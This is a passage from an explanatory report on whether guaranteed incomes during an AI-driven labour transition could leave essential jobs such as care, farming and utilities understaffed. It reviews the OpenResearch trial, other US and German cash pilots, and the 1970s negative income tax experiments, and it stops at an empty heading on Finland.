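# Income support and automation during an AI labor transition: work incentives, timing and the staffing of essential jobs

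## Why might guaranteed incomes leave essential work undone?

A guaranteed income is regular cash that a government or charity pays to a chosen group of people, with no conditions on whether they work or how they spend it. A universal basic income (UBI) goes to every adult or resident. A negative income tax is a guaranteed income that shrinks as the recipient earns more. Economists have argued about these payments for decades, but as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes, no country has permanently adopted a UBI.

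Artificial intelligence has revived the argument because people worry about displacement, which means losing a job, or the chance to get one, because technology now does the work. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suspects in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI will substitute for human cognitive abilities more generally than earlier technologies did. Displacement may well be uneven, because bathing a patient, picking fruit and repairing a burst water main also require manual work. So for some years a country could have office workers who have lost their incomes while hospitals and farms in the same towns still need staff. If the government guarantees incomes during those years, will enough people keep doing the work that machines cannot yet do?

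### Who put income support on the agenda in 2026

Several people building AI have called for payments of some kind. On April 17 Elon Musk proposed a "universal HIGH INCOME", paid by federal check, as the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) quotes the post and disagrees with it. Musk added that the checks would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would produce goods and services far faster than the money supply grew. That reasoning works only once the machines are producing what people want to buy. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Musk's forecast that work will become optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in 10 or 15. Checks that start well before then would go out while people still do most of the nursing and driving.

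Others are more guarded. Amodei would start with wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people forced into worse-paid jobs, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. Amodei would turn to long-term support such as a UBI if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told The Atlantic in May that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, according to Knight, and now favors giving citizens a stake in the wealth that AI creates. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI's April policy paper proposes a public wealth fund and fast-response safety net programs. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

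In October, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, kept basic income under consideration as a response to AI disruption, according to *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026). A few weeks later, a journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz whether the country would need one. Merz's party has always rejected the idea, but his answer was softer. According to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026), he had long been reserved about basic income and saw many drawbacks, but expected AI to change work so fundamentally that Germans would have to think about such questions in the coming years.

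Some critics think it is too early even to discuss guaranteed incomes. Writing in *Debatable*, Bourne (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees little point in debating an unaffordable new entitlement for a "labor-market apocalypse we haven't yet seen".

### The fear, in five premises

A 2026 commentary from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, illustrates the fear with a thought experiment. In 1900, about 40 percent of American workers worked on farms. Suppose someone had foreseen the tractor and persuaded Congress to pay everyone enough to live on modestly. Many of the people who left the farms would never have gone into factories, and the country would have had fewer cars and washing machines. If the payment had instead begun in 1979, when manufacturing employment peaked, service jobs would have grown less, and Americans would have had less medical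 care, fewer restaurant meals and fewer air conditioning repairs.

In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm argue that new technology enriches a society by freeing workers for more valuable jobs. They think a safety net could leave millions of those workers idle.

Both commentaries are about output in general, but some work matters more than other work. Leaving a dialysis session unstaffed can kill someone, which is far more serious than losing a restaurant meal because nobody cooks it. The argument that essential work will go undone because people will work less depends on five separate claims, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to each.

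1. Unconditional money makes people work less. Theory leans this way without settling it. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, set out the counterargument that cash can pay for the childcare or the transport that a parent needs in order to hold a job. People also work for structure and purpose, as Korinek (2022) points out in a Brookings Institution working paper. Randomized experiments, lotteries and permanent public dividends put the claim to the test, because researchers can compare people who received money with similar people who did not.

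2. The reduction is large. The same studies apply, but each result belongs to a payment of a certain size and length, made to a certain group. Nobody has observed a generous, permanent, national payment, so economists have to use models to get from the payments they have seen to the one they are asking about.

3. The reduction falls on essential jobs. An average fall in work might come mostly from students and from parents of small children, or it might come from the night shift in care homes. Only evidence by occupation can tell these apart. One useful quantity is the reservation wage, the lowest pay at which a person will accept a given job. Unearned income (money that does not come from working) tends to raise it, and the third premise needs it to rise more for lifting patients at 3 a.m. than for work in a shop.

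4. Wages and hiring do not make up for it. A care home that loses staff can offer more pay, and laid-off office workers might apply. The evidence here concerns how staffing responds to pay, how many displaced workers move into this kind of work, and who sets the budget. Governments pay for much of the care sector, so an employer there may be unable to raise wages when it needs to.

5. Machines cannot yet fill the gap. This turns on what robots and AI systems do in real wards, fields and vehicles. Researchers often measure exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, but exposure is not a forecast of job loss.

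Essential work would go undone only if all five conditions held, and most of them are matters of degree, so their sizes have to be compared. Suppose a region has 10,000 essential workers and a new payment reduces work by 4 percent across all jobs. If essential jobs lose a proportional share, the region loses the equivalent of 400 essential workers. If people leave those jobs at twice the average rate, it loses 800. Suppose also that higher pay brings in 500 people and machines take over the work of 100. The region then has 200 workers to spare in the first case and is 200 short in the second, and that shortage could be concentrated in two hospitals.

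### What counts as essential work

Governments had to define essential work during the COVID-19 pandemic, and did so very broadly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2020) announced its first list on March 19, 2020, as guidance for state and local officials and industry. The May version, in CISA's *Advisory Memorandum on Identification of Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers During COVID-19 Response* (2020), includes nurses, farmworkers and emergency dispatchers. It also includes call center operators, construction workers, people who sell pet supplies, shooting range staff, and health insurance billing staff who cannot work from home.

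CISA described its examples as "overly inclusive", which made sense when officials were deciding who should be able to keep working during closures. Leaving out a necessary trade could have broken a supply chain, while including a pet shop did little harm. But the list is a poor guide to staffing. It covers so many jobs that almost any fall in employment would look like an emergency, and it includes office and telephone work, where the fifth premise is weakest.

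Essential work is better defined more narrowly, as work whose interruption quickly endangers health, safety or basic supply. Five groups meet that test: hands-on care, food, transport, utilities such as power and water, and emergency services. In a hospital, washing patients is essential by this definition but billing is not, because bills can go out a month late without endangering patients.

The jobs in this group still differ in training and pay. Nurses and paramedics need licenses and years of training, while many farm and warehouse jobs take a few days to learn. Some jobs pay well, and others pay close to the legal minimum. The third and fourth premises could easily be true of home care but not of the power grid.

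### Two reasons why money can change how much people work

A home care aide who earns $20 an hour and works 35 hours a week makes $700. If the government starts sending her $200 a week, whatever she earns, her weekly income for the same hours rises to $900. She still earns $20 for each extra hour, but she is richer, and richer people tend to buy more of most things, including time off. She might work a few hours less each week or retire a year earlier. Economists call this the income effect, meaning the change in work that comes from being richer when hourly pay stays the same.

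Suppose a negative income tax replaces the flat payment. It guarantees her $550 a week if she earns nothing, and the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns, a withdrawal rate of 50 percent. When she works 35 hours and earns $700, her benefit falls by $350 to $200, so she still has $900 in total. But if she takes a day off, she now loses only half of that day's wages, because a larger benefit replaces the other half.

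| Hours worked per week | Income with no payment | Income with a flat $200 | Income with the negative income tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | $700 | $900 | $900 |
| 28 | $560 | $760 | $830 |
| 0 | $0 | $200 | $550 |

Giving up one seven-hour shift costs her $140 under the flat payment and $70 under the negative income tax. Quitting costs her $700 under the flat payment and $350 under the negative income tax. Since both schemes leave her with the same $900 at her current hours, if she cuts her hours more under the negative income tax, the difference comes from the lower reward for working. This is the substitution effect, the change in work that comes from keeping more or less of each extra dollar earned. A flat payment has only the income effect, while a negative income tax has both, and both push toward less work for anyone whose benefit it reduces.

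This holds for the payment alone, and someone has to fund it. Suppose the government sends every worker $550 a week and pays for it with a 50 percent tax on all earnings. The aide then has $550 plus $10 for each hour she works, the same as under the negative income tax. Participants in a trial funded by an outside foundation don't pay this tax, so they face only the income effect. Taxpayers in a national program would also face the substitution effect. The substitution effect can also favor work. If a flat payment replaces an older benefit that had a steep withdrawal rate, recipients keep more of each dollar they earn. A care home relies on the same effect when it raises hourly pay to fill a shift.

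### Two ways to measure the response

Studies of guaranteed income report their results in many units, and two of them make most results comparable. The first is the income elasticity of employment:

income elasticity of employment = percentage change in employment ÷ percentage change in income

Corinth and Mayhew calculate the elasticity by dividing the percentage change in employment by the percentage change in income. They measure the change in employment relative to the share of people who had a job at the start, and the change in income as a year of payments divided by yearly household income. Suppose a payment reduces the share of a group with jobs from 60 percent to 57 percent. That fall of 3 percentage points is 5 percent of the original share. If the payment is $6,000 a year and average household income is $30,000 a year, the payment raises income by 20 percent. The elasticity is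 −5 ÷ 20, or −0.25, and is negative because employment fell.

The income elasticity of work is the percentage change in work divided by the percentage change in income, and the income figure is often unreliable. Corinth and Mayhew wanted to measure income after taxes and benefits, but the trials they reviewed usually report a narrower measure. If a survey leaves out benefits that a family already receives, the new payment looks like a larger percentage increase in income than it is, and the estimated elasticity is too close to zero.

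A guaranteed income may reduce employment most among low-paid workers, including many care aides and farmhands, because the same payment raises their income by a larger percentage. A payment of $12,000 a year adds 40 percent to an income of $30,000 but 12 percent to an income of $100,000. If both groups have the same elasticity, meaning the same percentage change in employment for each 1 percent rise in income, the percentage fall in employment is more than three times as large in the poorer group. Evidence is needed to establish whether the elasticities are the same.

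The second measure is the earnings response per dollar:

earnings response per dollar = (earnings without the payment − earnings with it) ÷ amount of the payment

If the aide responds to her flat $200 by working 33 hours instead of 35, she gives up $40 of earnings, or 20 cents for each dollar she receives. A lottery prize arrives all at once, so researchers have to choose how many years to spread it over, and the estimated response per dollar depends on that choice.

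The two measures can give different results. The elasticity measures only whether people have a job, so the aide's two lost hours do not affect it. The earnings response includes shorter hours and moves to more pleasant jobs that pay less. A hospital loses staff hours when nurses go part-time as well as when they resign, so assessing the effect on staffing requires both figures, though neither shows which jobs people have left.

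### Before, during or after

Governments could start to pay at three different points, and each carries a different main risk.

- If they pay before displacement, people may leave essential jobs while no machine can replace them.
- If they pay as displacement happens, the money may come late or miss people, because officials first have to detect who has lost work and why.
- If they pay only after machines can do the essential work, displaced people may spend years without enough to live on.

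Each position has defenders, though few focus on essential jobs. Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, wants a secure income in place before any labor market crisis, both to share the wealth from AI and to compensate people for lost jobs. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is an example of paying as displacement happens, with support that grows as unemployment rises.

The Hoover commentary comes closest to the third position. It argues that if AI does destroy a large share of jobs, the economy will also have grown enormously, and the government can afford a UBI then. Korinek similarly reasons that if wages fall significantly, people will need income from outside the labor market, either from owning capital or from benefits. But both arguments make payment depend on overall jobs or wages, not on whether machines can staff a hospital. Office work could disappear on a large scale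 many years before a robot can safely lift a patient out of bed.

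## How much less did people work in recent guaranteed income experiments?

The timing of payments matters less if the payments hardly change how much people work. The best recent evidence comes from OpenResearch, which studied 1,000 low-income Americans who got $1,000 a month for three years. Sam Altman helped fund the study. Cities and charities have run more than 120 other pilots in the United States since 2017, and a German charity has paid for one with 107 recipients. Recipients worked more than the comparison group in some of these trials and less in others.

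### Work and earnings in Illinois and Texas

In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around Chicago and Dallas. Their household incomes in 2019 were at most three times the federal poverty line and averaged about $29,900. At the start, 58 percent had a job and 57 percent lived with children. Two nonprofits paid a randomly chosen third of them $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000, the control group, got $50 a month, partly to keep them answering surveys.

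The experiment measured something close to a pure income effect. The payment was tax-free and did not shrink when people earned more. The nonprofits left out people who received disability benefits or lived in subsidized housing, because they could have lost that support. Illinois also passed a law letting recipients keep food assistance and most other benefits.

Very few people dropped out of the trial, and 96 percent still took part in the last main survey, after about 30 months of payments. Everyone joined the $50 program first, and the researchers drew the names for the larger payment only once enrollment was complete. By then, the people most likely to drop out had often already left. The researchers also had the earnings records that employers file with state unemployment insurance agencies, so they did not have to rely only on participants' own reports.

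Recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than the control group. The paper calls this labor market participation, but the measure excludes people who were only looking for work. In the control group, 63 percent had a job, so the payment reduced the number of people working by about 6.5 percent. Recipients also worked 1.3 fewer hours a week. The control group averaged about 30 hours, counting people without jobs as zero, so hours fell by about 4 percent.

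The estimated fall in employment has grown over time. OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, a summary on its website, reports that employment fell by about 2 percentage points and individual earnings by about $1,500 a year. By September 2025, Vivalt and colleagues had raised the employment estimate to 3.9 points and estimated that household income fell by 29 cents per dollar received. In January 2026 they revised these figures to 4.1 points and 28 cents.

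The surveys alone show a fall in employment of 2.3 percentage points, while the employers' records alone show a fall of 6.6. Employers' records leave out much gig and contract work, so some people who seem to have stopped working might have moved into such jobs, but the researchers found no sign of this. Their combined estimate is 4.1 points with a standard error of 1.7, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points.

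The control group received $50 a month, so the earnings response per dollar is calculated from the difference in payments between the groups, which was $950 a month, or $11,400 a year.

individual: $1,800 ÷ $11,400 = 16 cents per dollar

household: $3,200 ÷ $11,400 = 28 cents per dollar

Both numerators are rough estimates. Most of the $1,800 is a $1,600 fall in wages, with a margin of error from about zero to about $3,400. The household figure is based on a survey question that asked for a single total, and the answers showed a $4,300 fall. Vivalt and colleagues scaled this down to $3,200 because a similar question about individual income had shown a bigger fall than their more detailed data did.

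The household figure is larger because other people in the home also worked less. Recipients and their partners together worked 2.5 fewer hours a week, and partners accounted for about half of that drop. Only a third of participants lived with a partner at the start, so each partner may have cut three or four hours. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the result is not statistically significant once they correct for the number of outcomes they tested. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper by the same team, also found that the income of everyone else in the household fell by about $1,700 a year. Partners were less likely to get a promotion or move to a better job, and other household members were more likely to be in education or training. A study of recipients alone would miss more than two fifths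 of the lost earnings.

The effect on work also varied among recipients. According to OpenResearch, recipients under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job, while there was no difference for those over 30. Single parents worked 2.8 fewer hours a week. Vivalt and colleagues found larger falls in work among people without a bachelor's degree, which most driving, farm and care aide jobs do not require. They treat all these comparisons as exploratory.

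In this trial, the fall in income was larger among people who started above the poverty line, even though $1,000 a month was a smaller percentage increase for them. This is some reason to doubt that a flat payment would reduce work most among the lowest paid. All the participants had fairly low incomes, however, so the result provides little evidence about the middle class.

### What recipients did instead

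Participants filled in 24-hour diaries on a phone app. Recipients spent about 1.4 fewer hours a week on paid work, and leisure took up the largest share of the time they gained. They also drove more. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, job searching or self-improvement. On average, then, recipients did not replace paid work with unpaid care, though some did. One, whom OpenResearch calls Nathan, halved a 50-hour week to be with his four-year-old son.

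Most of the fall in work came from people leaving their main job or not taking one, rather than dropping a second job or working shorter weeks. Low-paid jobs often have fixed hours, and at the start of the study 44 percent of workers would have preferred more or fewer hours. Losing labor this way is difficult for employers, because a nursing home, for example, can cover one missing shift more easily than it can replace an aide who has resigned.

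Recipients' spells without work also lasted 0.8 months longer on average than the control group's 7.8 months. In theory a longer search could lead to a better job, and there are hints that recipients became choosier. OpenResearch reports that they were 6 percentage points more likely to be looking for work, partly because fewer of them had a job. They sent about 0.8 fewer applications over three months than the control group, which averaged 5.5. Among those searching, recipients were 5.5 points more likely to insist on interesting or meaningful work. Neither the drop in applications nor the greater demand for meaningful work is statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

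Recipients may have been choosier about jobs, but they did not end up in better ones. Vivalt and colleagues compared 35 features of people's jobs, including pay, benefits, stability and treatment by managers, and found no overall improvement. Recipients' hourly wages were 13 cents lower, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. People who hold out for higher wages should normally get better pay or conditions when they accept a job, but recipients took longer to find much the same work. Economists whom the researchers had asked to predict the results came close on hours and employment but expected bigger gains in wages and training.

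The gap in work grew during the second and third years. It may have narrowed near the end, when recipients searched more for jobs. After the payments stopped, employers' records still showed recipients working and earning less, but the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

### Why small trials and large trials disagree

Corinth and Mayhew collected 122 American guaranteed income pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and together paid out about $481 million. Only 30 of them assigned the money at random and published results on employment. On average, the payments in those 30 trials made recipients 0.8 percentage points more likely to have a job. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, the payments made them 3.2 points less likely to have one.

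Most of the 30 trials were small. The median trial had 151 recipients and 175 people in the comparison group, and about half of participants had a job at the start. With groups of that size, chance alone can easily produce a difference in employment of 11 percentage points in either direction. In the 26 trials where the figure is known, an average of 37 percent of participants dropped out of the research. If the median trial lost that share, the 11-point margin would widen to about 14. If the payment really reduced employment by 3.2 points, about one in three trials of this size would still show higher employment among recipients. The published results range from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20, which is roughly what one would expect from so many small samples.

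But chance explains the spread of the results better than their average. Errors from small samples go both ways, so they should mostly cancel out over many trials. The 26 smaller trials average about +1.4 points, 4.6 points above the four largest, and chance would seldom produce a gap that wide. Something else probably raised the smaller trials' results, and dropout is an obvious candidate.

Almost all of the pilots relied only on surveys, and dropout from surveys can bias employment results in either direction. Without outside records, researchers can't tell which way. For example, if a trial has 100 recipients, 50 of them with jobs, 37 might stop answering, 10 with jobs and 27 without. Of the 63 who are left, 40 have jobs, so the employment rate appears to be 63 percent. If the comparison group loses workers and non-workers evenly, its rate stays at 50 percent, and the trial appears to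 raise employment by 13 points although nobody's job has changed. Some pilots also used loose definitions, and one counted unpaid work at home as employment.

Cash may really have helped more in some of the small trials, which often served people in unusual circumstances. But a simple average gives a pilot with 100 recipients the same weight as one with 3,202. Weighting each trial by its number of recipients changes the average from +0.8 points to about −0.4.

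The four largest trials have an average elasticity of employment with respect to income of −0.18, the same as OpenResearch's trial alone. In that trial, employment fell 4.1 points from 58 percent, or about 7 percent, and the payment of $12,000 a year was about 40 percent of the average household's income, so the elasticity is −7 ÷ 40, or about −0.18. At that rate, a payment that raised incomes by 20 percent would reduce employment by 3.6 percent, or 360 people in a region with 10,000 essential workers, if they responded like everyone else. The trials' income figures are probably too low, so the true response may be somewhat stronger.

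### The other large or long trials

The table compares the four largest American trials with two smaller ones that ran for years. Baby's First Years paid low-income mothers from the birth of a child, and Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen ran in Germany. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the German results. Corinth and Mayhew calculated the employment figures for the American trials or took them from the original reports.

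| Trial | Monthly payment | Length | Recipients | Comparison group | Change in share with a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch | $1,000 | 3 years | 1,000 | 2,000 | −4.1 points |
| Los Angeles | $1,000 | 1 year | 3,202 | 4,992 | −4 points |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | $300 to $400 | 9 months | 1,067 | 730 | +0.2 points |
| Compton, California | about $450 | 2 years | 695 | 1,402 | −5 points |
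| Baby's First Years | $333 | 76 months | 400 | 600 | −1 point |
| Germany | €1,200 | 3 years | 107 | 1,580 | −0.3 points |

The Los Angeles trial enrolled parents living below the poverty line. Their incomes averaged about $14,500, so the payment equaled more than 80 percent of their previous income. The official evaluation, *The American Guaranteed Income Studies* (Kim, Castro and colleagues, 2024), is much more positive about work than the table. It reports that the payment improved people's odds of having a full-time job as opposed to being out of work and not looking for any. That can be true even if total employment fell. Suppose 30 of every 100 people in both groups work full-time, but fewer recipients work part-time, more are looking for a job, and fewer are neither working nor looking. The ratio of full-time workers to people outside the labor force is then higher among recipients,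 even though fewer of them have jobs. The trial also lost 55 percent of its original sample, so neither the official result nor the 4-point fall in employment is very reliable.

Chelsea's payments were small and stopped after nine months. Vivalt and colleagues put them at $400 a month, but the spending total in Corinth and Mayhew's review implies about $300. The evaluators mainly wanted to know whether families could buy enough food, and they found no significant change in employment or hours. Compton's payments were only slightly larger but lasted two years, and that trial has the strongest response of the four, with an elasticity of −0.41.

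In Baby's First Years, one group of mothers received $313 a month more than a comparison group, which received $20 a month. Sauval, Duncan and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Cash Transfers and Maternal Employment*, found no detectable overall difference in whether the two groups did paid work during the child's first four years. The program was due to last 40 months and was later extended to 76, according to Pathways to Work, a US government database of employment programs. This result may be consistent with OpenResearch's, though the two are often contrasted. The difference in payments came to about $3,750 a year. If mothers gave up 16 cents of earnings per dollar, they would earn $600 less a year, which is hard to detect among 1,000 women whose earnings vary a lot. Vivalt and colleagues calculated a response per dollar from the Baby's First Years data and got a figure similar to their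 own.

The German trial was also small, with 107 recipients. Its participants were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had mostly been in work, and the payment raised their household incomes by 46 to 110 percent. Bernhard and colleagues had social security records for most of them and conclude that the payment did not affect employment. But they can rule out only effects larger than 5 percentage points, so they cannot exclude one the size of OpenResearch's 4.1 points.

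Other German results look much like the American ones. Recipients' working hours fell by 1.3 a week relative to the control group, and the share working full-time fell by 5 percentage points, while the share working part-time rose by 3. None of these differences is statistically significant at the usual threshold, although the full-time result comes close. Employers' spending on recipients' wages and social insurance fell by about €145 a month relative to the control group, or 12 cents per euro of guaranteed income, again with a wide margin of error. The main difference is that Germans seem to have moved to part-time work, whereas Americans left their jobs.

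The German researchers also asked about reservation wages, the lowest pay at which someone would accept a new job. Recipients gave a net wage of about €2,420 a month, and the control group about €2,500. The difference is too small to mean much, but it does not support the idea that people on a guaranteed income hold out for higher pay.

### Does cash remove barriers to work?

Supporters of guaranteed income expect it to increase employment by paying for the childcare, transport or training that people need to work. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment". The organization campaigns for guaranteed income and helped fund some early pilots. The review's examples include participants who trained as nursing assistants or truck drivers, jobs that a country would need to fill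 during an AI transition.

Some of Economic Security Project's best-known figures compare recipients only with their own past. In Seattle, employment among participants rose from 37 to 66 percent during the pilot, and in Saint Paul it rose from 49 to 63 percent by six months after the pilot ended. Both cities were recovering from the pandemic, and the organization gives no comparison group for either number. OpenResearch's data show how misleading this can be. Employment rose from 58 to 72 percent among its recipients, but it also rose from 59 to 74 percent in the control group.

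In a trial in Arlington, Virginia, with 200 recipients and 100 controls, recipients' median monthly income from work rose by 36 percent, against 9 percent in the control group. Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income* states that participants in Stockton, Los Angeles and Oakland found full-time work at up to double the usual rate. Relative to the control group, overall employment rose by 7 percentage points in Stockton, which had 131 recipients, and by 10 points in Oakland, which had 300. It fell in the much larger Los Angeles pilot, which had 3,202 recipients.

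In the OpenResearch study, Vivalt and colleagues also tested whether cash removed barriers to work. They asked people what kept them from working, including transport and childcare, and the payment made no significant difference to their answers. It did help some individuals, such as Lisa, who took an entry-level job that paid less than her living expenses, used the cash to cover the gap, and within two years had a salary close to six figures. Stories like hers are evidence that cash can help people into work, but too few people in this sample benefited in that way to outweigh those who worked less.

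Across the whole OpenResearch trial, most of the reduction in work came from main jobs, and time spent on childcare did not change. These results don't support another argument advocates make, that people who cut their hours mostly give up overtime or a second job to care for their children. The argument may hold for single parents, who were 18 percent less likely to hold two jobs, a finding Economic Security Project cites.

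An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) is correct that the Texas and Illinois experiment, the best of these trials, made people work less, earn less and spend longer without a job. Its verdict that UBI is "at best, costly and ineffective" goes much further and relies on a separate study of young children's development. Neither study tested a UBI, and whether the money in Texas and Illinois was well spent depends partly on how much one values the time people chose to take off. For every dollar received, households gave up 28 cents of other income and were 72 cents better off. Most recipients kept working, and a reduction of an hour or two a week doesn't support the fear that a guaranteed income would leave hospitals without staff.

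The loss of tax revenue was small, at about 4 cents per dollar paid in the American trial and 7.5 cents per euro in Germany, so economists who judge the payments by their cost to the government can reasonably call the effect modest. A hospital manager still cannot ignore it, because if 6 or 7 percent of care aides left at once, many wards that are already short of staff would struggle to cover their shifts. The evidence supports a moderate fall in work from a payment that is large relative to people's incomes, but not a rise in employment or a mass exit.

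### What short trials of young and poor volunteers can't show

The people in these trials differ from the workforce as a whole. Across the 30 American trials, household income averaged about $19,000, 71 percent of participants were women, and just over half had a job at the start. Nobody in the OpenResearch or German samples was over 40 when they joined, so neither trial can show whether a 58-year-old nurse would use the money to retire early. The German recipients came from more than two million people who applied online, and about half of them already supported a UBI. OpenResearch mailed its invitations, and its sample closely resembles other Americans of the same age and income, but its participants also had to volunteer.

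All of the American trials overlapped with the pandemic or its aftermath. Corinth and Mayhew note that the government was sending large payments to most households for part of that time, and that inflation then rose to levels not seen since the 1970s. OpenResearch reduces the problem by giving most weight to 2023, but jobs were still easy to find that year, so a recipient who quit could expect to find another one later. If AI were removing office jobs, people might hold on to the jobs they had, or they might give up looking for work.

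Recipients also knew when the payments would end. A standard economic model predicts that people who expect $1,000 a month for only three years will save about 90 percent of it and hardly change how much they work. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients saved very little. If people treat each check as money to live on, a permanent payment might not reduce work much more than a temporary one. But few people would abandon a career or turn down years of training because of a payment that stops after three years. Lottery prizes, the negative income tax experiments of the 1970s and permanent payments such as Alaska's dividend provide better evidence on the effects of larger or longer-lasting income.

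Finally, the recipients were scattered among millions of people who got nothing. When one warehouse worker in Dallas quit, the employer could hire someone else at the same wage. If every warehouse worker there received the money, employers might have to raise pay, which would draw some people back to work, and attitudes toward not working might also change. The headline results also combine all kinds of jobs, so they do not show whether the people who left had worked in nursing homes or call centers.

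## Does the response grow when payments are larger or shrink as people earn?

The recent American pilots paid at most $1,000 a month, and recipients kept all of it however much they earned. A government that wanted to replace lost salaries would have to pay more. It might also reduce the payment as people's earnings rise, because sending everyone the full amount costs far more. A larger payment strengthens the income effect, and reducing it as earnings rise adds a substitution effect, so both changes should make people work less than they did in the pilots.

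A program that withdraws its payment has two settings, the guarantee and the withdrawal rate:

payment = guarantee − withdrawal rate × earnings

break-even earnings = guarantee ÷ withdrawal rate

With a guarantee of $20,000 a year and a withdrawal rate of 50 percent, the payment reaches zero at earnings of $40,000. At a rate of 70 percent, it reaches zero at about $28,600. A lower rate lets recipients keep more of each extra dollar they earn, but it also brings better-paid workers into the program. Those workers now have more income and keep less of each extra dollar, and both effects push them toward working less.

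### Four experiments that withdrew the payment

Between 1968 and 1982, the US government tested the negative income tax in four experiments. According to Moffitt's *The negative income tax* (1981), the typical plan guaranteed a family an income near the poverty line ($6,191 a year for a family of four in 1977) and reduced the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Canada ran a similar experiment, Mincome, in the 1970s.

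The first experiment enrolled 1,357 low-income couples in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The second enrolled 809 rural families in Iowa and North Carolina, and the third enrolled 1,780 Black families in Gary, Indiana. All three offered payments for three years. The last and largest, in Seattle and Denver, enrolled 4,800 families and was the most generous, with an average guarantee of about 115 percent of the poverty line. More than half of its families could earn over twice the poverty line before their payments ended. Most were promised three years of payments, about a quarter were promised five, and a few were promised twenty.

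Burtless (1986), in *The Work Response*, pulled together the results for hours worked per year, compared with families that got no payments.

| Group | Average of the experiments | Seattle-Denver, all plans | Seattle-Denver, five-year plans at their peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands | −7% | −9% | −13% |
| Wives | −17% | −18% | −27% |
| Single mothers | −17% | −14% | −32% |

Women's percentages are larger partly because they worked fewer hours to begin with. On average husbands gave up 119 hours a year, or about three weeks of full-time work, and wives gave up 93.

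In Gary and Seattle-Denver, most of the fall in work came from people spending longer between jobs or outside the labor force. Those who stayed in work barely changed their weekly hours, which matches what OpenResearch found fifty years later. The encyclopedia article *Income Maintenance Experiments* reports that in Seattle-Denver, married men were 5 percentage points less likely to work at all during the year, and married women 11 points.

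The loss of earnings was large compared with the payments. Couples in the Seattle-Denver experiment received about $2,700 a year more than control families got from ordinary welfare, in 1985 dollars, and reported earning almost $1,800 less. Their reported earnings were therefore about 66 cents lower for each extra dollar they received, more than twice the household response in the OpenResearch trial. Burtless noted that taxpayers spent $3 for each $1 increase in a couple's income.

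The withdrawal of payments as people earned more probably did more than the money itself to reduce husbands' work. Economists have used the experiments to estimate the substitution and income effects separately, and Burtless averaged their estimates. For husbands, a 10 percent cut in take-home hourly pay reduces hours by about 0.9 percent through the substitution effect alone, and a 10 percent rise in income reduces them by about 1.1 percent. A 50 percent withdrawal rate halves the reward for an extra hour, which would reduce a husband's hours by about 4.5 percent. The $2,700 was worth about 13 percent of a Seattle-Denver couple's earnings, which would reduce his hours by another 1.5 percent. The calculation is rough because many families were already losing part of each extra dollar to taxes or welfare rules, so their reward for working fell by less than half.

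### Which way the flaws push the results

Vivalt and colleagues list several faults in these experiments, including misreported income, uneven dropout and errors in random assignment. These faults don't all bias the results in the same direction.

Underreporting of wages makes the fall in work look too large. A recipient who hid $100 of wages from the program got up to about $50 more in benefits, while control families gained nothing by hiding theirs. When researchers later checked the reports against employers' records in two of the experiments, the whole fall in earnings disappeared in Gary. In Seattle-Denver, husbands and single mothers had reported fairly accurately, but the fall in wives' earnings almost disappeared. Leaving out the wives' $710 fall in earnings lowers the couples' response from 66 cents per dollar to about 40.

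Because the payments were temporary, the experiments could understate or overstate the response to a permanent program. A family that expects money for only three years is less rich than one that expects it for life, so the measured income effect is too small. People also need time to react. Researchers estimated that husbands took 2.4 years to reach 90 percent of their full response, and single mothers 4.5 years. On the other hand, when the withdrawal rate is temporary, someone who wants a few months off work loses less income by taking them during the experiment than afterward. Burtless concludes that the experiments probably understate the response to a permanent program with a high guarantee and a withdrawal rate of 50 percent or less. For a low guarantee with steep withdrawal, the direction of the bias is unclear.

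At the same point in the experiment, husbands and wives who expected five years of payments had cut their work substantially more than those who expected three. Single mothers did not show this difference.

Dropout can bias the result in either direction, as it can in the recent pilots. Families that earned too much to receive a payment had little reason to keep answering questions. If they left the treatment group faster than similar families left the control group, the fall in work would look too large.

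Assignment was random only among families with similar incomes. To save money, the researchers put more of the poorer families on the least generous plans and more of the better-off families on the most generous ones. Comparing recipients with controls still works if analysts adjust for income. Governments would most like to know the effect of generosity, but comparing a generous plan with a meager one is much less reliable because the families differ as well as the payments. This could make the effect of generosity look larger or smaller than it was.

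### Finland let unemployed people keep the money

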